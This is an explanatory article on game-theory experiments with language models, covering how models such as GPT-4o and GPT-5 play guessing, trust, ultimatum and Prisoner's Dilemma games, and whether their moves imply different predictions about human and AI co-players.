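# What language models predict human and AI co-players will do in games

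## The games and the basic ideas

Game theory studies choices whose results depend partly on what others choose. Economists have had people play its standard games for decades, and more recently researchers have given the same games to large language models. These are the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they produce text in reply to written instructions, called a prompt. In some experiments, researchers tell the model whether it is playing with humans or other AIs and check whether its moves change.

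In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models play a number-guessing game in October 2025. The player whose guess is closest to two-thirds of the average guess wins. Twenty-one of the models played differently against humans than against other AIs, with median guesses of 20 and 0 respectively. The gap suggests that these models expected humans to guess higher than AIs. The size of that expected difference and the safety of the inference depend on the rules of the game and on what the models were trying to achieve.

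A co-player is the other participant in a game, human or AI, and can be called an "opponent" in a competitive game or a "partner" in a cooperative one. Each outcome gives each player a payoff in money or points. A player's prediction, which economists usually call a "belief", is the probability it assigns to each action the co-player might take or, if the actions are numbers, the average action it expects. A player's preference is how it values outcomes, including any weight it gives to the co-player's payoff. A self-interested player gives that payoff no weight. Prediction and preference together determine a player's best response, which is the action with the highest expected payoff given what the player predicts. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only its own action.

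### The guessing game and level-k reasoning

In the guessing game, all players pick a number from 0 to 100 at the same time, and the player whose number is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a fixed prize. Suppose three players pick 20, 40 and 60. The average is 40, two-thirds of that is about 26.7, and the player who picked 20 wins.

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) explains that the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. Even if everyone picked 100, the target would be only 66.7, so there is no point in guessing higher than that. If nobody guesses above 66.7, the target cannot exceed 44.4, which rules out guesses above 44.4 too. Repeating this step lowers the ceiling by a third each time until only 0 remains. But each step after the first relies on the other players having reasoned through the earlier ones. Ruling out guesses above 44.4, for example, makes sense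 only if the others have already ruled out guesses above 66.7.

Most people guess well above 0. Nagel ran the two-thirds version with groups of 15 to 18 people. Their first guesses averaged 36.7, and nobody picked 0. A player who predicted that average would have guessed about 24.5, and one who guessed the equilibrium of 0 would have lost. Guessing 0 is a best response only if a player expects the others to guess 0 or very near it.

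Nagel described such guesses with a model of limited foresight, which economists now call level-k reasoning. A level-0 player picks at random, or picks some obvious number, and its guess averages 50. A level-1 player assumes that everybody else is at level 0, so its best response is two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes that everybody else is at level 1 and guesses 22.2. In general, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, which gives 14.8 at level 3 and 9.9 at level 4. The guesses approach 0 but don't reach it at any finite level, and a level-10 player would still guess about 0.9. Almost half of the first guesses in Nagel's two-thirds sessions were close to the level-1 or level-2 guess.

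A player's guess can also be used to infer its prediction. If the player wants to win and best-responds, dividing its guess by two-thirds gives the average it predicted, so a guess of 20 implies a prediction of 30, and a guess of 0 implies a prediction of 0. An implied prediction is the prediction that would make the observed choice the best one, given an assumed preference. It is a poor measure of how far the player can reason, because a player who knows the equilibrium will still guess about 22 if they expect the others to guess 33, as will a player who can manage only two steps of reasoning. A model that guesses 0 against AIs has produced the equilibrium answer at least once, which makes limited ability a less likely reason for its guess of 20 against humans.

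The number of players also matters. With two players, the lower guess always wins because the target lies below the midpoint between the guesses. Guessing 0 is then at least as good as any other choice, so a player doesn't need to predict what the opponent will do. For this reason, *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), a laboratory experiment with 72 students, used the two-player game to test reasoning ability and the three-player game to study what people expect of others. Kim's prompts don't give the number of players, but they refer to opponents in the plural, so predictions should matter there. Group size also shifts the best response somewhat, since a player's own guess is part of the average. If the other players average 50, the guess that lands exactly on the target is 28.6 with two co-players and 33.3 in a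 very large group.

### When the prediction decides the move

The link between prediction and choice is easier to see in games with only two moves. In the stag hunt, two hunters separately choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching the stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) takes this game from a story in Rousseau. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects in separate cells can each stay silent (cooperate with the other) or confess (defect). Skyrms gives both games small payoffs, which the table lists for one of the two players.

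| Game | Player's move | Payoff if the co-player hunts stag or cooperates | Payoff if the co-player hunts hare or defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | 4 | 2 |

Take the stag hunt, and let q be the probability, in the player's own estimate, that the partner hunts stag. The expected payoff of an action is the payoff in each case multiplied by the probability of that case, added up:

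- hunting stag: 4q + 0(1 − q) = 4q
- hunting hare: 3q + 3(1 − q) = 3

Stag is the better choice when 4q is greater than 3, or q is above 0.75. A player who thinks the partner is 90 per cent likely to hunt stag expects 3.6 from stag and chooses it. At 50 per cent, the same player expects only 2 from stag and chooses hare. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria, and a self-interested player's choice between them depends entirely on its prediction. An observer can therefore infer the prediction from the move, but only roughly. A player who hunts stag put q at 0.75 or more, but the move doesn't show whether it was 0.8 or 0.99.

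Now do the same sum for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with q as the probability that the co-player cooperates:

- cooperating: 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q
- defecting: 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q

Defecting is better by 1 whatever q is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that a player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defecting is better. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players would get more if they both cooperated (3 each instead of 2). A self-interested player defects whether it expects cooperation or defection, so we can't tell from its move which one it expected.

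A model that cooperates in a single round of this game may well do so because of its preferences. A player that cared about the co-player's payoff as much as its own would compare total payoffs. If the co-player cooperates, the total is 6 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the co-player defects, the totals are 5 and 4. This player therefore cooperates in both cases and, like the selfish player, doesn't need to predict the co-player's choice. A player does need a prediction if its preference depends on that choice, for example if it is glad to cooperate with a cooperator but hates to be exploited.

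Repetition also makes the prediction matter, because a move now can affect what the co-player does later. Skyrms describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each round has a 60 per cent chance of being followed by another. Players have two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. Over the whole game, two conditional cooperators can expect 7.5 each and two constant defectors 5 each. When a constant defector plays a conditional cooperator, the defector can expect 7 and the cooperator 4. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt, and conditional cooperation is the best response for a player who thinks it more than two-thirds likely that the co-player has chosen it too. Results from one-shot and repeated versions of the game are therefore quite different evidence about predictions.

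### The trust, ultimatum and dictator games

The other three games are about dividing money. In the trust game, also called the investment game, two players start with $10 each. The first mover sends any part of their $10 to the second mover, the experimenter triples this amount, and the second mover returns as much or as little as they like. If the first mover sends all $10, the second mover has $40 and can make both players better off than they began by returning $15. But a self-interested second mover keeps everything, so a self-interested first mover who foresees this sends nothing. EconPort's *Investment Game*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, gives this outcome as the equilibrium. Reasoning from the last move back to the first in this way is called backward induction.

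The first mover's decision depends on how much they expect the second mover to return. Each dollar sent becomes three, so the first mover gains by sending money if more than a third of the tripled amount comes back. In the original experiment by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe, summarised in EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of 32 first movers sent something, and the average amount sent was $5.16.

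In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split $10 and a responder accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. A self-interested responder accepts any positive amount, so in the self-interested equilibrium the proposer offers nothing or the smallest possible sum, say $1, and the responder accepts. But a selfish proposer may offer more if it doubts that the responder will accept so little. Suppose it thinks an offer of $1 has a 40 per cent chance of acceptance and an offer of $4 has a 90 per cent chance. It would then earn $3.60 on average by offering $1 (0.4 × $9) and $5.40 by offering $4 (0.9 × $6), so the larger offer is the selfish choice. EconPort's *Ultimatum Game* gives two possible reasons for offering money, altruism and fear of rejection, and an observer can't distinguish them from the offer alone.

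In the dictator game, one player divides the $10 and the other cannot reject the split. A self-interested dictator keeps it all. Because the dictator has no reply to predict, giving money away suggests a preference. EconPort's *Dictator Game* (2006) describes the game as a control for strategic motives in other bargaining games. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, ran the ultimatum and dictator games for real money and found significantly different outcomes. They concluded that fairness alone could not explain how people behaved.

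Much like a dictator, a player who moves last doesn't have to predict what the co-player will do. The second mover in the trust game and the responder in the ultimatum game already know what the co-player has done, so their moves in a single round are evidence only of their preferences. Evidence about predictions has to come from first movers or from games in which everyone moves at once.

### How a model plays

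A language model plays by answering a prompt. The researcher writes out the rules, often in words close to the instructions given to human subjects, and asks for a move in a fixed format. If the experiment compares human with AI co-players, the prompt also contains a partner label, the words that identify the co-player as human or AI. Kim used three prompts that differed only in this label: "humans", "other AI models" and "AI models like you". Each prompt asked for the reasoning first, so that the model could work through the problem in writing before it guessed a number.

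The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs because a model normally picks each word partly at random. Kim therefore ran every prompt 50 times on every model, and reported medians because some models answered 0 on some runs and well above 0 on others. The 50 runs are repeated answers from one player, so they show how consistent that model is, but another model may behave quite differently.

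Researchers can also ask a model to predict what its co-player will do. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) ran the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o through 50 sessions of small trust games, ultimatum games and Prisoner's Dilemmas in which one player moves first. Each scenario was a separate conversation, so the model had no record of its earlier moves. In each one, it gave its own choices and estimated what the other participant would do. This estimate is a stated prediction, which may differ from the prediction implied by the model's own move. The study did not label the other participant as human or AI, so we cannot tell whether GPT-4o's estimates were about a human.

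The payoffs in these experiments are usually imaginary. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o that each point was worth a hypothetical $0.50, and raising this to as much as $5,000 did not change the results. Barak and Costa-Gomes, by contrast, paid their student participants £17 on average. Real money can matter a lot to how people play. Forsythe and colleagues could replicate the outcome of the ultimatum game when they paid the players but not when the players were unpaid. It is unclear what would count as paying a model. To infer an implied prediction, we have to assume that the player is trying to do well by some known standard. When a model plays for imaginary points, the main reason to assume this is that it was asked to in the prompt.

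## Telling a prediction about a partner from a preference toward the partner

Suppose a language model plays the ultimatum game for 100 points and offers 40 to a human but only 20 to another AI. It may predict that humans reject low offers more often than AIs do, or it may give more weight to a human's points than to an AI's. Both explanations fit the two offers, which economists call an identification problem.

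If a player chooses its best response, its choice depends on both its prediction about its partner and its preference toward the partner. An observer who sees only the choice can't tell which prediction and preference the player had if several combinations would make that choice the best one. To find out, the observer must assume or separately measure one of the two.

### One offer with two explanations

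Two proposers might both offer 40 points out of 100, one because it is selfish but afraid of rejection, and the other because it is fair-minded, even though it is certain that the responder will accept anything. The fair-minded proposer values a split at the points it keeps minus a penalty for inequality, which is the squared gap between the two payoffs, divided by 80. If it keeps 70 and offers 30, the gap is 40 and the penalty is 1,600/80 = 20, so the split is worth 70 − 20 = 50.

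| Offer | Chance of acceptance, in the selfish proposer's estimate | Selfish proposer's expected points | Value to the fair-minded proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | −25 |
| 10 | 20% | 18 | 10 |
| 20 | 40% | 32 | 35 |
| 30 | 60% | 42 | 50 |
| 40 | 90% | 54 | 55 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |

Both do best by offering 40. So does a mildly fair-minded proposer with half the penalty for inequality, if he thinks an offer of 30 has an 80 per cent chance of acceptance and an offer of 40 has a 95 per cent chance. All three proposers make the same offer out of different mixtures of fairness and fear of rejection.

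In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) worked through a similar example with six types of proposer. Three are selfish, and the other three value an outcome by multiplying the two players' payoffs. Their best offers when dividing 100 points are as follows.

| What the proposer expects | Best offer if selfish | Best offer if fair-minded |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance rises from 50% for an offer of 0 to 100% for an offer of 50 | 25 | 50 |
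| Chance rises from 0% for an offer of 0 to 100% for an offer of 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Chance rises from 0% for an offer of 0 to 100% for an offer of 100 | 50 | 67 |

Four of the six types offer an even split, which experimenters had taken as evidence that people prefer fairness.

Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that people's predictions are correct, so they only have to work out the preference. Manski thinks this is often implausible, because a player trying to learn how others behave has the same limited data and the same difficulties as the economist. The assumption is especially awkward for language models, because the accuracy of their predictions is one of the things researchers want to test. Still, Castillo, Cross and Freer later showed that, under mild assumptions, choices alone put testable limits on a player's preferences in simple bargaining games.

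Predictions and preferences may also change separately from one model to the next. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked models from 2023 and 2024 standard psychology questions. The larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences and more rational answers to questions about beliefs. The questions were about things like gambles and probabilities rather than co-players, and the models are old. But if the same happens in games, a newer model's offers could differ from an older one's because it predicts something different about its partner or because it has different preferences.

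### Taking the prediction away, or asking for it

In a dictator game, where the partner can't reject the offer, the selfish proposer from the first table gives 0 and the fair-minded one still gives 40. The mildly fair-minded proposer gives 30, so fear of rejection accounted for the other 10 points of its ultimatum offer. This comparison assumes a player has the same preference in both games.

An experimenter could also tell the two proposers apart by asking how likely a responder is to accept an offer of 20. The selfish proposer would answer 40 per cent and the fair-minded one 100 per cent.

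Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, separated predictions from preferences in a representative sample of the Dutch population. In March 2004, 377 people proposed splits of €10 in an ultimatum game and 260 others did so in a dictator game. The ultimatum proposers also estimated how many out of 100 people would accept each possible offer. Bellemare and colleagues estimated preferences from the ultimatum choices and these predictions, then used the preferences to calculate what dictators would give. The result was close to what the dictators in the experiment gave.

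They then repeated the calculation, assuming that proposers knew the true acceptance rates. The result implied that 67.1 per cent of dictators would give nothing and almost none would give €4.50, which was actually the most common gift. Responders rarely accepted very low offers, so a proposer who knew this would have had a selfish reason to offer more. The calculation therefore wrongly attributed some of the proposers' fairness to fear of rejection.

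Bellemare and colleagues used the Dutch estimates to simulate the offers of several groups of men without jobs. Every group mostly offered close to half, but the reasons differed. Highly educated men under 35 thought that lower offers were less likely to succeed, while men over 54 with little education disliked unequal splits.

A dictator game can't separate every preference, however. Some people may choose by asking what would happen if everybody acted as they do, which economists call a Kantian concern. Suppose the experimenter triples whatever the dictator gives, and each player is equally likely to be the dictator. An altruist gives everything if it values a point for the co-player at more than a third of a point for itself. A Kantian gives everything if the Kantian concern makes up more than a third of its motivation. Below these thresholds, each gives nothing. Van Leeuwen and Alger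 (2021), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, use this result to explain why they chose games in which both players make decisions. These games can separate the two motives, but interpreting a player's choice again requires knowing what the player predicted the other would do, so the researchers asked subjects for their predictions.

### Asking, inferring and reading activations

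Asking a player for a prediction assumes that the player acts on the number it gives, which is far from certain with a language model. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that a model's answer may have no connection to its decisions, and that training may lead a model to state distorted probabilities.

People's answers are not entirely reliable either. Bellemare and colleagues asked some proposers how many people would accept each offer and others how many would reject it. Those asked about acceptance gave lower acceptance rates than the other group's answers implied, although the two questions were logically the same. Researchers can also question a model indirectly through iterated in-context learning, in which they give the model its answer from one round as evidence in the next.

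Researchers can infer a player's prediction from its choice without asking for it, but they must assume what the player prefers and that it chose its best response. If the proposer who offered 40 is selfish and sure that the responder will accept, it expects 60 points. An offer of 30 would leave it 70 points if accepted, so it must think the chance of acceptance is below 60/70, or about 86 per cent. For an offer of 20, the limit is 75 per cent. If the proposer was instead fair-minded, these implied predictions may be wrong, because it could have offered 40 even if it expected the responder to accept anything.

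Researchers can't assume that a model will have the preference they tell it to have. Lu and colleagues instructed the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to be purely self-interested and earn as many points as possible. As second mover in a single-round trust game, it still returned points 97 per cent of the time, even though it would have earned more by keeping them.

The third method uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover a prediction from them. They need examples with known answers to train it, such as activations from many games labelled with whether the co-player went on to cooperate.

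Yamin and colleagues caution that these labels bring in outside information. If some prompts mention that the co-player has broken promises, the activations may encode this, and the probe can learn from the labels that such co-players tend to defect. The probe can then forecast defection even if the model never predicted it. Reading a model's internal prediction this way therefore assumes that the model has formed one and uses it to choose, and a probe's accuracy can't establish either. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which companies don't usually provide for their commercial models.

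### Paying for accurate predictions

When economists ask people for predictions, they often pay them according to a scoring rule, a formula that sets the payment based on the forecast and the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters earn the most, on average, by reporting the probability they really believe.

The quadratic rule is one proper rule. Suppose a player believes the co-player is 70 per cent likely to cooperate, and the rule pays $10 minus $10 times the squared error. The error is the distance between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection.

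- Reporting 0.7 pays $9.10 if the co-player cooperates and $5.10 if not, or $7.90 on average.
- Reporting 1 pays $10 or nothing, or $7.00 on average.
- Reporting 0.5 pays $7.50 in either case.

More generally, if the player believes the probability is p and reports r, the expected payment in dollars is 10 − 10p(1 − p) − 10(r − p)². The player controls only the last term, so the expected payment is highest when r equals p. The error has to be squared for this to work. If the rule paid $10 minus $10 times the plain error, a player who believed the probability was 0.7 would earn $5.80 on average by reporting 0.7 and $7.00 by reporting 1.

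van Leeuwen and Alger used a quadratic rule. They paid each subject for their choices in one randomly selected game and for the accuracy of their predictions in another, so nobody could insure a risky move by betting against it. But the rule is proper only for people who care about average earnings and not about risk. A risk-averse person may prefer a report closer to 0.5, which makes the payment more certain. On a separate lottery task, van Leeuwen and Alger classified 83 per cent of their subjects as risk-averse, so even these paid predictions may lean somewhat towards the middle.

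A scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest only if they want the money, so it's doubtful that this argument applies to a language model. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o that accurate guesses would earn points, but it received nothing. Yamin and colleagues think it is difficult to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation, and hard to justify assuming that it values any particular reward. An unpaid model may still answer accurately, since developers train models to answer questions well, but researchers can't cite the scoring rule as a reason to believe that it does.

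Paying for accurate predictions may matter less than this suggests, at least for people. Bellemare and colleagues didn't pay for accuracy, and they cite two earlier studies in which payment didn't significantly change people's stated predictions. These results don't show whether a model states the prediction it acts on. Comparing a model's stated predictions with its choices is a more direct check.

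### Which question comes first

Asking players for a prediction can change the choice they make next. They may become more cautious after estimating that most people defect, or the question may lead them to think about the co-player for the first time. The evidence from people is mixed. Van Leeuwen and Alger cite three experiments that compared players who had to state predictions with players who didn't. Two used games about contributing to a common fund. Stating predictions lowered contributions in one and raised them in the other. The third experiment found no effect.

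Asking for the choice first helps keep the prediction question from influencing it, but the player may then adjust the prediction to justify that choice. Van Leeuwen and Alger asked for choices first in every game. Their subjects played 18 games, though, so after the first one they knew that a question about predictions was coming.

Yamin and colleagues use a remedy that works with language models but not with people: they ask for the prediction and the decision in separate conversations, so neither answer can influence the other. But if a model's answers vary from run to run, the prediction it gives in one conversation may not be the one behind its choice in the other.

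Lu and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o to give its choices and then its guesses in a single answer of at most 20 characters. GPT-4o read all the questions before answering, so being asked to guess could have affected its choices. It had also already written its choices when it wrote its guesses, so the choices could have affected the guesses.

The prompt also contained two sample answers, with guesses for the Prisoner's Dilemma of 50, 50 and 50 per cent in one and 35, 70 and 40 per cent in the other. GPT-4o's own guesses averaged 53, 67 and 33 per cent, close enough that the samples may have influenced them.

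### GPT-4o's choices and stated predictions

Lu and colleagues used games from van Leeuwen and Alger. Each game had six versions with different payoffs. GPT-4o gave a complete plan, or strategy, for moving first and for moving second. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the strategy covered whether to cooperate as first mover, in reply to cooperation and in reply to defection. In the trust game, it covered whether to invest and whether to return points. In the ultimatum game, it covered whether to offer an equal split and whether to accept an unequal one. For each decision, GPT-4o also estimated what percentage of other participants would make the same kind of choice.

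The human figures come from 136 people who played the same games for money at Tilburg University (Lu and colleagues report 112 people, but identical averages). The table shows average percentages over the six versions of each game.

| Decision | Humans who did this | Humans' prediction of others | GPT-4o runs that did this | GPT-4o's prediction of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate first | 30 | 33 | 97 | 53 |
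| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate in reply to cooperation | 31 | 28 | 98 | 67 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate in reply to defection | 6 | 11 | 2 | 33 |
| Trust game: invest | 44 | 42 | 97 | 59 |
| Trust game: return points | 33 | 28 | 95 | 64 |
| Ultimatum game: offer an equal split | 51 | 50 | 96 | 61 |
| Ultimatum game: accept an unequal split | 91 | 83 | 92 | 63 |

On average, people expected others to act roughly as they did themselves. GPT-4o mostly expected others to cooperate much less than it did, which Lu and colleagues call an inconsistency between its beliefs and its actions. But a generous player can reasonably expect others to be less generous. We would need to know what GPT-4o was trying to achieve before we could say that its choices and predictions conflict.

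A second mover's replies are the best evidence of a preference toward the partner, because a second mover has nothing to predict. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o could earn 90 points by defecting against a cooperator or 45 by cooperating. The prompt told it to maximise its points, but it cooperated in 90 per cent of runs. This suggests that its goal, if it had one, was not simply to earn points for itself.

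GPT-4o's first moves are much weaker evidence of generosity. In that same version, it expected 63 per cent of others to cooperate in reply to cooperation and 32 per cent to cooperate in reply to defection. If those predictions were right, cooperating first would earn about 32 points on average and defecting first would earn 39, so a selfish player would defect. But in three of the other five versions, a selfish player with GPT-4o's average predictions would cooperate first, and in all six trust games such a player would invest.

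Fear of rejection explains GPT-4o's ultimatum offers almost as well as fairness does. GPT-4o expected only 36 per cent of responders to accept 15 points when the proposer would get 85. Given its predictions, an equal split has the higher expected payoff for the proposer in three of the six versions, and in the other three the proposer gives up less than 3 points on average by choosing it. People expected far more responders to accept. Given their average predictions, the unequal offer has the higher expected payoff in every version, so the people who offered an equal split were giving up more than GPT-4o was.

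### What the estimates add

Lu and colleagues also summarised GPT-4o's preferences with a formula from van Leeuwen and Alger:

value = (1 − κ) × own points + κ × own points if the co-player followed the same plan − α × points behind − β × points ahead

Each quantity is an average over the ways the game could go, with equal chances of moving first or second. The fairness terms are α, the dislike of ending up behind the co-player, and β, the dislike of ending up ahead. The Kantian term, κ, replaces the prediction about the co-player with the player's own plan, while the rest of the formula uses the player's stated predictions. A purely selfish player has all three equal to zero. A fourth number, λ, measures how randomly the player departs from the plan with the highest value.

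| Estimate | GPT-4o | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| α (dislike of being behind) | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| β (dislike of being ahead) | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| κ (Kantian concern) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| λ (randomness) | 1.77 | 7.19 |

With the stated predictions held fixed, the estimates attribute GPT-4o's cooperation mainly to a strong dislike of being ahead. In the earlier example, the player replying earns 90 points for defecting and 45 for cooperating. Defection leaves the co-player with 10, so the player is 80 points ahead. Leaving the Kantian term aside, defection is worth 90 − 0.61 × 80 = 41.2 to a player with GPT-4o's β, less than the 45 from cooperating, so the player cooperates. With the human β, defection is worth 70.8, so the player defects.

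The Kantian term doesn't explain GPT-4o's reply here. If two players with the same plan cooperate first and also cooperate in reply, each gets 45. If they cooperate first but defect in reply, one gets 10 and the other 90, for an average of 50. A player who cared only about the Kantian term would therefore prefer the second plan to the first, which GPT-4o usually chose.

The human estimates average over different kinds of people. In the version of their study published in November 2024, van Leeuwen and Alger divided their subjects into two or three types. Every type combined some Kantian concern with a dislike of being ahead, a dislike of being behind, or both.

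Lu and colleagues treat the numbers for GPT-4o as a compact description of its behaviour and don't claim to have recovered its true preferences. Its choices hardly changed when the payoffs did, so a fixed habit of cooperating where possible would fit them about as well as a dislike of being ahead. The choices also depended on the wording of the prompt more than a stable preference should. With the original instructions for human subjects, GPT-4o cooperated in reply to defection in 95 per cent of runs, compared with 2 per cent under the reworded prompt in the main experiment.

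The stated predictions may not be independent of the preferences either. Lu and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-4o on 400 worked examples each, one to maximise its own points and the other to give equal weight to its own points and the Kantian term. Both sets of examples contained the same predictions, taken from the human averages: 33 per cent of others cooperate first, 28 per cent cooperate in reply to cooperation and 11 per cent in reply to defection. After training, the selfish copy predicted that 50 per cent of others would cooperate first, and the Kantian copy predicted 85 per cent. If training that changes preferences also changes stated predictions in ordinary models, putting those predictions into the formula won't fully separate the two.

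GPT-4o is an old model, and in this experiment it had to answer without reasoning first. Lu and colleagues gave the same games to OpenAI's o3-mini (January 2025) and o4-mini (April 2025), which reason before they reply. These models are also old now, but they behaved very differently from GPT-4o. They almost never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma or returned points in the trust game, and they expected only 3 and 12 per cent of others to return any. In the ultimatum game they nearly always offered the unequal split and expected more than 90 per cent of responders to accept it. If those predictions are right, offering 15 points and keeping 85 earns about 80 on average, compared with 50 for an equal split.

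## Whether models expect humans to reason less deeply than AIs

The guessing game is useful for studying predictions because preferences matter less in it than in most games. The prize is fixed, so generosity can't make the group better off, and a player who wants to win only has to predict the other guesses well. If a model guesses lower against AIs than against humans, it probably expects AIs to guess lower, but it takes more evidence to show that it expects them to reason more deeply.

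### Kim's 28 models

In October 2025, Kim tested 13 models from OpenAI, ten from Anthropic and five from Google. Each model answered each of three prompts 50 times, for a total of 4,200 guesses. The prompts asked how the model would approach its guess "strategically to maximize your chances of winning" and told it to think step by step. Kim gave models that can reason before answering the largest reasoning budget available.

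Kim sorted the models into three profiles, using their median guesses and a statistical test of whether each model's guesses differed between labels:

- Twelve models guessed between 12.5 and 22 against humans and 0 against AIs, whether the prompt called them "other AI models" or "AI models like you".
- Nine models also guessed lower against AIs, but most of them stayed above 0.
- Seven models either made no reliable distinction between humans and AIs or guessed higher against "AI models like you" than against "other AI models".

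Kim judges that 21 models, the groups of 12 and 9 combined, distinguish between their opponents. Their overall median guesses are 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. The table gives the median guesses of 12 individual models.

| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against AI models like you |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| o1 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
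| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.25 | 3.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite also guessed significantly lower against other AIs than against humans. Kim left them out of the 21 because their guesses rose again for "AI models like you". With them included, 23 of the 28 models treated humans and AIs differently.

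However, Kim's figures overstate the size of the effect across all the models. Kim reports that all 21 models in one group guessed lower against other AIs, by 15.6 points on average, but that group includes only models that guessed lower. Across all 28 models, the average drop is about 12.4 points.

The models that ignored the labels were mostly old or small. Claude 3 Haiku guessed 33 against every opponent, while Claude 3 Opus, the largest model of the same generation, guessed 20 against humans and 14.4 against other AIs. Kim concludes that models start to distinguish humans from AIs as they become more capable.

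### What the guesses imply

If the group is large, the medians of 20 and 0 imply predicted averages of 30 for humans and 0 for AIs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's guesses imply predicted averages of 30 for humans and 13.5 for other AIs, and GPT-4o's imply 33 and 22.5.

A model's prediction that humans will average 30 implies that they reason for slightly more than one step. The predicted average is not far below the 36.7 that Nagel's subjects averaged.

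The size of the group, which Kim's prompts leave out, changes the conversion a little. With n players in total, a guess that lands exactly on the target implies that the others average

guess × (3n − 2) / (2(n − 1)).

For a guess of 20, this gives 35 with three players and 31 with eleven. For a guess of 0, it gives 0 with any number of players.

A guess of 0 implies a surprisingly confident prediction. Suppose a model plays against ten others and tied winners share the prize. If all ten guess 0, the model gets an eleventh of the prize by guessing 0 and nothing by guessing 1. But if nine guess 0 and one guesses 20, the target is about 1.2, so a guess of 1 wins the whole prize and a guess of 0 wins only a tenth of it. If these are the only two possibilities, 1 is the better guess when the chance that one player guesses 20 exceeds about 9 per cent. A model that guesses 0 is therefore either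 predicting with near certainty that every AI in the group will do the same, or giving the equilibrium answer without working out whether it is a best response.

Some of the models Kim tested clearly weren't best-responding. GPT-3.5 Turbo's guess of 50 would imply that it expected everyone else to average 75. GPT-4.1 nano usually guessed 0 against humans too, which would make sense only if it expected them to play the equilibrium. For models like these, converting a guess into an expectation about other players is meaningless.

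### From lower guesses to deeper reasoning

Kim concludes that the 21 models see AIs as more rational than humans. The argument has five steps:

1. The model guesses lower against AIs than against humans.
2. It wants to win, and it best-responds to its prediction.
3. So it predicts that AIs will guess lower than humans.
4. It predicts this because it thinks AIs reason more deeply.
5. Players who reason more deeply are more rational.

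There is good independent evidence that models guess lower against AIs. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral in an 11-player version of the game, also in October 2025. It described the opponents as humans, language models, experts or the model itself. The table shows the level of reasoning that best matched each model's play, with "equilibrium" for models that guessed 0.

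| Model | Against humans | Against language models | Against experts | Against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| o3-mini | 2 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 2 | 4 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 4 | 4 | equilibrium |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 3 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
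| DeepSeek V3 | 4 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2 | equilibrium | 5 | equilibrium |

All eight models played at a deeper level against language models than against humans. Those that played at level 2 against humans treated them as level-1 players.

The assumption that models best-respond is reasonable for the better ones. When Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli told models how many levels deep their opponents would reason, most could work out the best response even at fairly deep levels. Reasoning models did this much better than the others, and many of the mistakes in the guessing game were arithmetic errors.

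Kim never asked the models what they expected their opponents to guess, so the predictions in step 3 are all inferred. Kim published the models' written reasoning, but the classification of models uses only the numbers they guessed.

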